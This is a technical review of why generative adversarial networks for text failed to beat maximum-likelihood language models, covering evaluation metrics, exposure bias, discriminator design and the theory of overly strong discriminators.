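Maximum likelihood beats LeakGAN on both quality and diversity. In the table, the other three GANs have lower quality but more diversity than maximum likelihood. The temperature sweep settles that comparison in favor of maximum likelihood, which becomes more diverse at higher temperatures and still has better BLEU scores than they do. Maximum likelihood also beat FM-GAN, the strongest method without reinforcement learning, in a test using a model that FM-GAN's developers supplied.

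BLEU-5 compares sequences of at most five words, so Caccia and colleagues repeated the comparison with two measures based on separate language models. The language-model score measures how probable the generated sentences are under a model trained on real text. The reverse score measures how probable real text is under a model trained on the generated sentences, and it is poor if those sentences are nonsense or cover too little of the variety in real text. Maximum likelihood again did better than the GANs throughout.

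Montahaei and colleagues reached the same result in a separate study of SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN, with temperatures from about 0.3 to 5. They introduced MS-Jaccard, which compares how often each n-gram occurs in real and generated text, so it falls if a model produces nonsense or leaves out common phrases. On image captions, RankGAN had a better BLEU-5 than maximum likelihood (0.38 against 0.33) but a worse Self-BLEU-5 (0.40 against 0.27). MS-Jaccard, with n-grams of up to five words, was 0.15 for RankGAN and 0.21 for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood also did best on their combined measures for news, film reviews and artificial data.

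### What adversarial training did to a pretrained generator

Comparing a generator before and after adversarial training is more informative than comparing it with a rival model, because the network and the data stay the same. Caccia and colleagues concluded from a sudden rise in test loss that entropy dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial updates began. The higher loss could also mean that the generator had got worse in other ways. They left open whether adversarial training changes what the model has learned or just narrows its output inefficiently.

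The drop in entropy explains how the early papers could report better sentences. A generator with less entropy produces fewer odd words, which raises its quality scores, much as lowering the temperature does. Zhu and colleagues had already suspected that some newly published models only shifted the balance between quality and diversity.

Their own experiments on image captions also showed a decline after pretraining. They measured how closely the relationships between words in generated text matched those in real text. Every GAN in this test had its best score during pretraining, and only LeakGAN kept its score once adversarial training started. This may be because only LeakGAN returned to maximum-likelihood training at regular intervals.

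In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training changed a generator's bits per character. They gave the generator real text and recorded the probability q it assigned to each actual next character. The score is the average of −log₂ q, so lower is better. They trained SeqGAN on text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and spaces. It scored 1.85 after pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, which means the geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct character fell from about 0.28 to 0.25. The score kept getting worse as adversarial training continued.

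Tevet and colleagues emphasise the much larger gap between SeqGAN and the best language models of the time, which scored between 1.19 and 1.40 bits per character. Most of this gap did not come from the discriminator, because SeqGAN already scored 1.85 before adversarial training. A GAN without pretraining scored 3.31, not far from the 4.75 of random guessing. Bits per character also favours maximum likelihood, which optimises it directly. The generator always continues real text in this test, so the score would not reflect any gain from learning to continue its own text.

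When researchers searched for good settings, the best GANs were often those that adversarial training changed least. Caccia and colleagues' best GANs had a long pretraining phase and the smallest learning rate, which is the size of each update. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) found the same pattern in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*. By their main measure, the best results came from the lowest learning rate for the generator after pretraining, which they regarded as equivalent to no adversarial training.

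### Human ratings and repeated runs

Semeniuta and colleagues also objected that GAN papers reported only their best run, even though results varied widely with the settings and the random starting point. They searched for good settings with a budget of 100 trials, retrained the best configuration of each model seven times, and reported averages. They trained generators of similar size, nearly all single-layer LSTMs, on 600,000 short sentences. For each model, three human raters scored each of 200 samples from 1 to 5 on whether it was grammatical and understandable.

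Their main measure was the Fréchet distance, which they adapted from work on images. A pretrained network turns each sentence into a vector, and the distance compares the average and spread of the vectors for real and generated sentences. The distance rises if the samples are poor or cover too few topics.

The table compares maximum likelihood with two of their GANs. One is the simplest form of SeqGAN, with a single score per sentence and no rollouts. The other passes the discriminator's gradient through blends of words and uses no pretraining.

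| Measure | Maximum likelihood | Simplest SeqGAN | GAN with blended words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (higher is better) | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.197 |
| Self-BLEU-4 (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 1.464 |
| Language-model score (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 | 221 |
| Reverse language-model score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 | 2,273 |
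| Human rating (higher is better; real text: 4.27) | 3.37 | 3.49 | 1.40 |

The simplest SeqGAN has slightly better quality than the maximum-likelihood language model and clearly worse coverage. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model, and that the language model was not convincingly better than this GAN. Their human ratings differ by 0.12, which is less than the GAN's standard deviation of 0.22 over repeated runs. Semeniuta and colleagues did not vary the temperature, so the language model might match the GAN's quality at a slightly lower temperature.

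More detailed rewards did not help in these tests. Raters gave 3.27 to a SeqGAN that received a reward for every word and only 2.78 to the one that used rollouts.

### A language GAN trained from scratch

The best evidence in favour of language GANs comes from ScratchGAN, the model that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained without pretraining. They combined several known techniques:

- The discriminator is an LSTM that reads the sentence word by word and gives a reward of 2D − 1 after each word, where D is its estimate that the text so far is real. The generator therefore gets useful feedback even when the whole sentence is obviously fake.
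- Each update uses a large batch, of 512 sentences for news and 768 for Wikipedia text, which reduces the noise in the policy gradient.
- Several forms of regularisation keep the discriminator from memorising the training set.
- Both networks start with word vectors that already reflect the meanings of words.

Together, these changes reduced the Fréchet distance on EMNLP News from 0.084, for a SeqGAN without pretraining, to 0.015. The larger batches contributed most. Training was also stable. In 50 runs with different random starting points, the distance averaged 0.018, and no run diverged or showed mode collapse. This is strong evidence that adversarial training on text need not be unstable.

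ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on the Fréchet distance for both news and Wikipedia text. It also copied fewer long phrases from the training set. It did better than earlier GANs on BLEU and Self-BLEU but worse than maximum likelihood, and its samples seemed less diverse, judging by the language-model scores. Its perplexity on news was 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word of a real text, so ScratchGAN was on average about as uncertain as if choosing among 154 equally likely words.

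Perplexity favours maximum likelihood, which minimises it directly. The Fréchet distance similarly favoured ScratchGAN, because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used it to decide which version of ScratchGAN to keep. They chose the maximum-likelihood models by perplexity, and each method did better on the measure used to select it. The Fréchet distance is also less sensitive to word order than BLEU, so it may miss some of the grammatical errors that hurt ScratchGAN on other measures. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues claimed only that ScratchGAN was comparable to maximum likelihood, with slightly better overall meaning and worse local consistency.

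### Weaknesses of the measurements

The news results show how unreliable BLEU is. Real sentences have a BLEU-5 of 0.23, while the maximum-likelihood model has 0.32, even though its sentences are plainly worse than a journalist's. When Caccia and colleagues adjusted the temperature until the model's BLEU scores matched those of real text, its sentences were often incoherent and sometimes ungrammatical. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice as high as for real text.

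Semeniuta and colleagues' GAN with blended words had nearly the same BLEU-4 as their language model, but it wrote sentences such as "a little girl is wearing dogss". De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a model that chooses each word from statistics on sequences of up to five words. Its samples were very poor, but its BLEU-5 was almost identical to that of real text and its Self-BLEU-5 was slightly better.

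Self-BLEU can miss mode collapse. Semeniuta and colleagues simulated it by removing whole topics, such as fiction, from a collection of real sentences. BLEU and Self-BLEU did not detect the loss, while the Fréchet distance and the reverse language-model score got much worse.

Using BLEU and Self-BLEU together doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues built a fake model that usually copies a real sentence from the reference set and sometimes outputs random words. The copies raise its BLEU, and the random words lower its Self-BLEU. On news text, its BLEU-4 was up to 0.21 higher than that of real sentences with the same Self-BLEU. They concluded that a model can do better on both measures without being closer to real text. The BLEU curves in the temperature sweep are therefore not enough on their own to establish that maximum likelihood is better.

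The case against language GANs therefore depends on agreement between measures with different weaknesses. The test loss, bits per character and perplexity all favour maximum likelihood by design, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspect that scores based on other language models do too. MS-Jaccard and the Fréchet distance have no such obvious bias. Maximum likelihood scored best on MS-Jaccard and beat every GAN except ScratchGAN on the Fréchet distance. This agreement is good evidence that the GANs of 2016 to 2019 brought no general improvement over maximum likelihood, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

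All these experiments used small models and simple tasks. The generators were mostly LSTMs with one or two layers. The version of EMNLP News used for ScratchGAN has about 300,000 sentences of at most 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 5,700 words. The models generated text without prompts, so the goal was to match the whole distribution of real text, and any loss of diversity counted against them.

A model that answers questions has a different goal. Li and colleagues note that developers of systems that respond to an input usually care most about how people rate the output, and caution that their own conclusions do not carry over directly to such systems. If a learned referee makes answers better but less varied, a developer may well accept the loss of variety. To show that the referee caused the improvement, however, the developer would still have to compare the result with the original model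 sampled at a lower temperature.

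## Competing explanations of why language GANs lost

Treating language GANs as a precedent means assuming they failed because a learned scorer that keeps changing is a poor training signal. There are at least five other explanations. Adversarial training may have had little to add, either because exposure bias was a minor problem or because maximum likelihood training already serves the same goal. Or it may have had something to add but was held back by noisy gradients, discriminators that gave poor guidance, or experiments that were too small. Each explanation leads to different expectations for today's pretrained models.

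### Exposure bias was a smaller problem than expected

Exposure bias was the main reason for building language GANs. A model that has only learned to continue real text may accumulate mistakes when it continues its own. A discriminator that scores the model's own samples could correct this, but it would help much only if the accumulated mistakes were substantial.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested how serious exposure bias was. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text by maximum likelihood, then had it write 20 tokens after either a real opening or one of its own. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real openings would be much better, and the gap would widen with longer openings. On five automatic measures, including BLEU, the gap was about 1 per cent or less and did not widen. Human raters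 scored the quality of the continuations at 3.61 out of 5 after real openings of 60 tokens and 3.59 after the model's own. The gap in how well the continuations fitted their openings was larger, about 3 per cent, but the model's openings were themselves worse than the real ones.

The model also recovered from mistakes. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a real opening, BLEU fell by 6 to 10 per cent, but the effect faded as the model kept writing.

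He and colleagues constructed an artificial example to show what serious exposure bias would require. Real texts consist of two words, each A or B with equal probability. The model starts with A 90 per cent of the time, and its prediction of the second word has an error of 0.4 after A and zero after B. Its average error is 0.20 after real openings but 0.36 after its own, because it usually starts with the word after which it predicts worse. They argue that maximum likelihood is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that predicts well after B has probably seen many texts starting with B, and would therefore start with B often.

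ScratchGAN did slightly better when continuing its own openings than when continuing real ones, so it had avoided exposure bias. It was still worse than maximum likelihood on most other measures, which suggests that avoiding exposure bias was not enough.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They gave GPT-2 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and had it continue each one to a total length of up to 512 tokens. A copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for real text. If the average error per token is ε, the total error over T tokens is Tε if errors don't accumulate and at most T²ε if they do. The measured error grew almost quadratically with length. Perplexity doesn't capture this growth because it is measured only on real text. It correlated at 0.9997 with the average error after real text but at only 0.40 with the error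 per token during generation.

The accumulated error was still much closer to the minimum than to the worst case, which is 512 times the minimum for 512 tokens. Ordinary sampling produced 39 per cent more error than the minimum, and always picking the most probable word produced 61 per cent more. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 reduced the excess to 25 per cent, so a developer can reduce accumulated error without adversarial training.

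These results are compatible with He and colleagues' if accumulation matters mainly over hundreds of tokens. Most language GANs generated sentences of 20 to 50 tokens. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) found another sign of accumulation by training one discriminator on ordinary generated text and another on text in which every generated word followed real words. The first discriminator's advantage over the second grew with text length. But the second also recognised generated text fairly well, so exposure bias was only one of the differences that made generated text recognisable.

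Behaviour cloning means training a model to predict an expert's next action, and for text it is the same as maximum likelihood. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the number of examples needed need not grow with sequence length when training uses the logarithmic loss, as maximum likelihood does. Earlier theory suggested that it could grow with the square of the length. The proof assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A student model much smaller than its teacher may violate the second assumption.

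If exposure bias was small, adversarial training had little to gain from curing it. That doesn't explain why it often made generators worse.

### Policy gradients were too noisy

Noise could explain the damage. Che and colleagues attributed the failure of text GANs partly to reinforcement learning, which is unstable when rewards are sparse and the discriminator keeps changing. *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (2023) adds that a discriminator is easier to train than a generator, so useful rewards become rare, and that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) also blames the similarity of the sampled sentences, which all come from one model. Its remedy is to vary the sampling temperature during training and average scores from several layers of the discriminator, including some that respond to short phrases.

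ScratchGAN supports this explanation, since larger batches, which reduce noise, contributed most to its improvement. GANs that pass a gradient through blends of words avoid the noise, yet they did not beat maximum likelihood. This is weak evidence against noise being the only problem, because blending introduces bias, which could also explain the failure. Semeniuta and colleagues' finding that a reward for every word did not help is harder to reconcile with the noise explanation, since more detailed rewards should make it easier to identify the words responsible for a bad score.

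A fairer test keeps the policy gradient and varies its noise. TextGAIL and ColdGANs do this, and they also show how much the discriminator's quality matters. SelfGAN uses a discriminator without a policy gradient.

### Discriminators gave poor guidance

Wu and colleagues suspected that earlier language GANs lacked a reliable discriminator. Their system, TextGAIL, applies Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) to text. GAIL trains an agent that has examples of an expert's behaviour but no reward, using the discriminator's score as the reward. In TextGAIL, the prompt is the situation and the whole generated text is the action.

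The generator is GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The discriminator is RoBERTa, a pretrained network for analysing text, with 125 million. After some training of the generator by maximum likelihood, TextGAIL repeats these steps:

1. Collect generated texts and human-written ones, with human texts making up 30 per cent at first and less later.
2. Show the discriminator a real and a generated text for the same prompt. It gives each a number, h_real and h_gen, and softmax turns these into probabilities. The generated text's reward is exp(h_gen) / [exp(h_real) + exp(h_gen)].
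3. Normalise the rewards, and give every human text a fixed reward of 2.
4. Train the discriminator to assign a higher probability to the real text.
5. Update the generator with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the probability of a text.

Wu and colleagues call the discriminator contrastive because it compares two texts. An ordinary discriminator scores each text alone, and the training signal it gives the generator weakens once it can easily tell real from generated text.

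TextGAIL did best on tasks with a prompt. People compared its output with that of the same GPT-2 model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood. When the task was to write a sentence containing given words, they preferred TextGAIL in 60 per cent of cases and the maximum-likelihood model in 35 per cent. For story endings, the figures were 61 and 23 per cent. There was no significant difference on image captions or news sentences generated without a prompt.

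Wu and colleagues also removed one component at a time, using the task with given words. On this task, maximum likelihood had a BLEU-2 of 15.74 and a Distinct-2 of 8.66. Distinct-2 measures diversity as the share of word pairs that are different.

| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU-2 (higher is better) | Distinct-2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TextGAIL | 14.85 | 16.23 | 9.50 |
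| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.94 | 15.14 | 9.14 |
| Ordinary instead of contrastive discriminator | 17.26 | 13.72 | 8.40 |
| No PPO | 111.08 | training diverged | training diverged |
| No human texts in the generator's training | 132.63 | training diverged | training diverged |
| SeqGAN with pretraining | 140.42 | training diverged | training diverged |

These results support both explanations. Without PPO or the human texts, training collapsed even with a pretrained discriminator, as one would expect if noise was the main obstacle. Once training was stable, pretraining the discriminator raised BLEU-2 from slightly below that of maximum likelihood to slightly above it. The contrastive design mattered even more. However, rewarding human texts works much like adding some maximum-likelihood training, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the stability can't be attributed entirely to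 the discriminator.

To test what it had learned, the discriminator was also given short stories and had to choose the sensible ending from two options. It was right 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood. Without pretraining, the discriminator scored 51.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.

Early discriminators, such as Che and colleagues', were already very accurate, but a discriminator can be accurate on typical samples and still be wrong about the ones that matter. Scialom and colleagues demonstrated this with discriminators trained on summaries from a single generator, sampled at different temperatures. The table shows the average probability each discriminator assigned to a text being human-written.

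| Discriminator trained on | Human text | Most probable words (temperature 0) | Ordinary samples (temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Samples at temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Samples at temperatures 0, 1 and infinity | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The discriminator trained on ordinary samples gave the generator's most probable text scores almost as high as those for human text. The reward was therefore least reliable on the kind of text that summarisation systems usually output.

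Scialom and colleagues responded by sampling at a low temperature during training, so that both networks concentrated on likely text. To keep the generator's update correct on average, they multiplied each sample's reward by its ordinary probability divided by its low-temperature probability. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the probability of "slept" rises from 0.5 to 0.658 and that of "sang" falls from 0.2 to 0.105. Weights of 0.76 for "slept" and 1.9 for "sang" cancel out the change in how often each word appears.

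The resulting systems were called ColdGANs. The best version mostly used nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable words at each step. The generator and discriminator were both copies of T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters. The table compares these systems on writing questions about a passage and summarising news. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

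| Training method | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 15.94 | 42.34 |
| Ordinary GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 13.23 | 38.98 |
| ColdGAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 16.04 | 42.58 |
| ColdGAN, mostly nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 16.86 | 42.54 |

The change in sampling made the difference for the ColdGANs. At a temperature of 1, a 20-word sentence almost always contains at least one very improbable word, so most exploration produces text that is hardly worth learning from. Pretraining the discriminator was not enough by itself, because the ordinary GAN had a pretrained discriminator and still did worse than maximum likelihood. Sparse rewards did not prevent success, because the ColdGANs' reward was only 1 or 0.

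The improvements were modest and uneven. With BART, a larger model, human raters scored the ColdGAN's questions higher for fluency than those from maximum likelihood training (4.36 against 3.80), but slightly lower for whether the passage answered them (4.01 against 4.11).

SelfGAN trains the generator without a policy gradient. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *To Beam Or Not To Beam*, used the discriminator to guide a search for good text, then trained the generator on the results by maximum likelihood. The search, which resembles the one in Go programs, extends promising openings, scores them with the discriminator, and can abandon an opening that proves unpromising. In one example, it dropped a question beginning "What was the name of the game" and started again with "How". The discriminator learned to distinguish the texts found by the search from human ones.

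When both methods used the same standard decoding, SelfGAN had higher BLEU-4 scores than maximum likelihood, with 20.5 against 19.7 for questions and 17.0 against 15.9 for summaries. Human raters gave SelfGAN's summaries 3.9 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.2 for maximum likelihood, with about the same factual accuracy. Training and evaluating SelfGAN on the news data took about 27 hours, while training with maximum likelihood took two.

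SelfGAN's success is further evidence that the discriminator contained useful information that policy gradients did not convey well to the generator. TextGAIL, ColdGANs and SelfGAN all kept training the discriminator alongside the generator and improved on maximum likelihood in some tests. A changing scorer is therefore not enough to make adversarial training fail, which contradicts a premise of the argument from precedent.

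### Maximum likelihood already does the same job

*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) argues that adversarial training is an indirect way to maximise likelihood. GANs are useful for images partly because many image generators can't easily compute the probability of a given picture. A language model already computes the probability of a text, so a developer can maximise it directly.

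Their simplest example is a unigram model, which chooses every word independently of the others. Maximum likelihood training counts how often each word occurs in real text. The adversarial method generates text, looks for a word whose frequency differs from its frequency in real text, and adjusts that word's probability. If "the" makes up 6 per cent of real words but only 4 per cent of generated ones, the method raises its probability. If this procedure converges, it reaches the same frequencies that counting gives immediately.

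The general argument uses a distinguisher f, a discriminator that gives high scores to text it considers generated. Its advantage is the difference between its average score on generated text and on real text:

α(f) = Σₓ q(x) f(x) − Σₓ p(x) f(x)

A perfect distinguisher has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0.

A log-linear model scores a text by a weighted sum of features fᵢ, such as word counts, and turns the score into a probability:

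q(x) = exp[Σᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(x)] / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible texts. Substituting this formula into the KL divergence gives

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log p(x) − Σᵢ θᵢ Σₓ p(x) fᵢ(x) + log Z

The first term does not depend on θᵢ. The derivative of log Z with respect to θᵢ is the average of fᵢ over the model's own output, Σₓ q(x) fᵢ(x). Therefore

∂KL(p ‖ q)/∂θᵢ = Σₓ q(x) fᵢ(x) − Σₓ p(x) fᵢ(x) = α(fᵢ)

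The gradient for each weight equals the advantage of its feature as a distinguisher. At the maximum likelihood optimum, all these advantages are zero, so none of the features distinguishes generated text from real text. A GAN that converged within this family of models would reach the same solution.

Neural networks also learn their features, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues proved a more general result. If a distinguisher f has an advantage of at least a on the training data, one can build a better model by making the texts it suspects less likely:

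q′(x) = q(x) · exp[−a · f(x)] / Z′

where Z′ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new model's cross-entropy on the training data is lower by at least a²/2. In the example with two outputs, real data contain A with probability 0.8 and the generator produces it with probability 0.2. A distinguisher that scores B as 1 and A as 0 has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The new model produces A with probability 0.31, and its cross-entropy falls from 1.33 to 1.00, more than the guaranteed 0.18. The converse also holds. A model with lower cross-entropy can serve as the basis for a distinguisher against the old one, as long as the ratio between their probabilities is bounded.

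For whole texts, Z′ is a sum over too many possibilities to compute. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore apply the distinguisher one token at a time. Given the beginning of a real text, it must distinguish the real next token from one the model generated, so the sum covers only the vocabulary. If the distinguisher's average advantage is b, each correction lowers the cross-entropy of a text of N tokens by at least Nb²/2. A model that starts with a cross-entropy of 4 per token needs at most 800 corrections before the available distinguisher's advantage falls below 0.1.

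This token-level version doesn't fully replace a discriminator that reads whole generated texts. The distinguisher always sees real text before the token it judges, as the model does in maximum-likelihood training, so it never tests how the model continues its own mistakes. The distinguisher's small advantages on individual tokens can also add up over a long text.

Maximising likelihood and being hard to distinguish from real data are different goals when the model cannot represent the real distribution. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling human ages with a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum. Maximising likelihood sets that maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower maximum would give that person a probability of zero. But the model then puts about 17 per cent of people over 100, which is easily recognised as false.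 A model with a maximum below 100 would be harder to distinguish from real data, even though its likelihood is zero.

The same problem arises when a small language model learns from a much larger teacher. Each correction in the proof enlarges the model by adding the distinguisher to it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that a developer may as well train a larger model from the start, but someone who needs a small model can't do that.

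Hidden reasoning is another exception. Suppose a model writes a chain of reasoning r before its answer y, while the reference data contain only answers. The probability of the answer is

q(y) = Σᵣ q(r) · q(y | r)

and there are far too many possible chains of reasoning to compute this sum. A developer can estimate it from samples, but the direct calculation that makes adversarial training redundant is no longer available. A discriminator avoids the sum because it only needs to see the finished answer.

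The equivalence also describes only the optimum, not how well training reaches it. Image GANs behave very differently from image models trained by likelihood, so a shared theoretical optimum may be a poor guide to practice. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might generalise to good texts that are missing from the training data, where maximum likelihood gives no direct guidance. Finally, redundancy would explain why GANs achieved the same result less efficiently, but not why Scialom and colleagues' ordinary GAN lost more than three points of ROUGE-1. Explaining that loss requires a problem in training, such as noise.

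### The experiments were too small

Most language GANs used small LSTMs and little data. A maximum-likelihood model of that size would not look impressive today either, so the early failures may be weak evidence of what adversarial training can do. Image GANs had also seemed limited until BigGAN showed in 2018 that they improved greatly with larger networks and batches. In text, the breakthrough came from large transformers trained by maximum likelihood, and no one tested language GANs at that scale.

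The language GANs performed worse than maximum-likelihood models of the same size, so small scale can explain their failure only if adversarial training improves more with scale than maximum likelihood does. It may, because the policy gradient is inefficient when the generator is weak. A model trained by maximum likelihood learns something from every token of real text, while a weak generator trained on scores rarely produces a sample worth imitating. On this view, adversarial training should come after pretraining, when the model already writes well and needs only refinement.

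The limited evidence on size is mixed. Pretrained generators made TextGAIL and ColdGANs possible, as this view would suggest. But on question generation, ColdGANs beat maximum likelihood by 0.90 BLEU-4 points with T5-small and by only 0.37 with the larger BART, which has 400 million parameters. On summarization, the advantage was 0.92 points with T5-small and 0.30 with BART. The models also differed in pretraining, and Scialom and colleagues had chosen the settings for T5-small, so this comparison can't establish a trend.

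### What to expect from pretrained models

If exposure bias was a minor problem, discriminators should improve short answers only a little and long ones perhaps more. Even that benefit would not require a discriminator, because any reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, whether the score comes from a learned referee or a program that checks the answer.

If noise was the main cause, training should work better with pretrained models, because more of their samples deserve a high reward. Larger groups of answers and algorithms such as PPO and GRPO should help too. Training should be unstable even with a fixed program that checks answers, because it too gives one score for a long text.

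If language GANs lost because their discriminators gave poor guidance, a large pretrained referee should do better, especially when it compares two answers to the same prompt. But the ColdGAN experiments suggest that the referee also needs training on the kind of output it will judge. A referee could do well on a general test and still give misleading rewards after the language model's style or sampling temperature changes.

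If maximum likelihood already achieves what a discriminator would, adding a discriminator should help little when a developer has complete reference texts and a large enough model. It should help most when the model is a small student or when the reference texts leave out the reasoning. Two recent methods address these cases. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) trains a student to imitate a teacher, and Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) uses examples of expert answers to train a model to reason.

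If language GANs lost because the experiments were too small, adversarial fine-tuning should become more competitive as models grow, and the old results should have little bearing on current systems. Testing this would require comparing adversarial and maximum-likelihood fine-tuning at several model sizes, with the same data and computation for both.

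## When the discriminator is too strong

A discriminator is too strong when it separates real from generated samples so well that its scores no longer show how the generator could improve. In language GANs, the usual symptom was that every sentence in a generated batch scored close to zero.

In practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. In theory, a better discriminator should help, because the closer it comes to the ideal D∗, the more accurately the generator's loss reflects the Jensen–Shannon divergence between generated and real data. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gives a mathematical explanation for images and other continuous data.

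### Perfect discrimination

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of samples it can produce. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if the supports of the real and generated data lie some distance apart, there is a smooth discriminator that scores every real sample exactly 1 and every generated sample exactly 0, with zero slope at all these points. An image generator learns from that slope. If small changes to a picture leave its score at 0, the generator gets no information about which change would make the picture more realistic.

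Two image distributions can overlap very little even if the images look alike. If a generator turns 100 random numbers into a picture with 12,288 colour values, all its pictures lie on a thin surface, of at most 100 dimensions, within the space of all pictures. Real images probably lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces are like two curves on a sheet of paper, which normally cross at isolated points, if at all, so a random point on one curve has zero probability of lying on a crossing. A second theorem shows that a perfect discriminator exists in this case as well, with zero slope almost everywhere. The theorem assumes that the surfaces do not line up exactly, which an arbitrarily small random shift is enough to ensure.

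Under these conditions the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, ln 2, and both KL divergences are infinite. These values stay the same however close the surfaces are, so gradient descent cannot reduce them.

Arjovsky and Bottou tested this by training an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing the generator, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. It could distinguish real images from generated ones even after 25 passes, when the generated images were very good.

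An actual discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If its scores and slopes together differ from the perfect ones by less than ε, the gradient of the original generator loss is smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the samples respond to the generator's parameters. At ε = 0.01 the limit is about 0.01M. In the experiment, the gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator iterations. A developer therefore has to find a compromise by trial and error, because a weak discriminator gives inaccurate gradients and a strong one gives almost none.

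The non-saturating loss, −log D, avoids the vanishing gradient but makes training unstable. Its gradient contains the slope of D divided by D. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, both are close to zero for generated samples, so their ratio depends on tiny errors. A slope of 0.001 gives a ratio of 0.1 if D is 0.01 and 100 if D is 0.00001. Arjovsky and Bottou treat the errors in D and its slope as independent random noise and show that each component of the update then follows a Cauchy distribution. This distribution has no finite mean or variance, so averaging over more samples doesn't make the update more reliable.

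They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but their experiment supports the same conclusion. Unless the GAN had already converged, the gradients of this loss grew drastically and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates lowered image quality.

### The Wasserstein remedy

Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding random noise to real and generated images before the discriminator receives them, which spreads out both distributions until they overlap. They also proposed a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

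Suppose all real data lie at point 0 on a line and all generated data at point 5. The Wasserstein distance between them is 5. Moving the generated data to point 4 lowers this distance to 4, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at ln 2 until the two points coincide.

*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) made this a training method by replacing the discriminator with a critic f, which can output any number. The distance is

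W(p, q) = max over f: Σₓ p(x) f(x) − Σₓ q(x) f(x)

where the slope of f may not exceed 1 anywhere. In the example, the best critic is f(x) = −x. Its slope is the same at every point, so it shows the generator which way to move however far away the real data are. The ideal score of an ordinary discriminator lacks this property because it depends only on how common real and generated samples are at exactly that point, as *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs* (2020) explains.

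The critic does not saturate, so a developer can and should train it fully before updating the generator. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) describes a common way to enforce the required slope limit, which is to penalize the critic's slope at points on the lines between real and generated samples.

The remedy suits images better than text. A change in a pixel's brightness has a definite size, but the distance between "slept" and "barked" has no obvious value. FM-GAN used distances between learned features of sentences, but maximum likelihood still did better. A generator trained with a policy gradient also never uses the critic's slope, so a cleaner slope doesn't help it directly.

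### Whether the theorems apply to text

Softmax gives every word a probability above zero. A language model can therefore produce any string in principle, including every real text, and the supports of real and generated text overlap. The conditions of Arjovsky and Bottou's theorems fail, and no discriminator can be perfect. (Nucleus sampling brings exact zeros back.)

In practice the overlap can still be negligible. In a simplified case, every token of a real text is 1.1 times as probable under the real distribution as under the model. These ratios multiply, so the ideal discriminator's confidence grows quickly with length.

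| Length in tokens | p(x)/q(x) | Ideal discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 100 | about 14,000 | 0.9999 |
| 500 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | practically 1 |

Actual ratios vary from token to token and some are below 1, but small average differences accumulate in the same way. Current models write answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens, much longer than the output of most language GANs. The discriminator may therefore be more likely to overpower the generator now, unless the models' better predictions make up for the extra length. Developers also often have only one reference answer per prompt, which adds to the risk because a large discriminator could memorise these answers and reject everything else.

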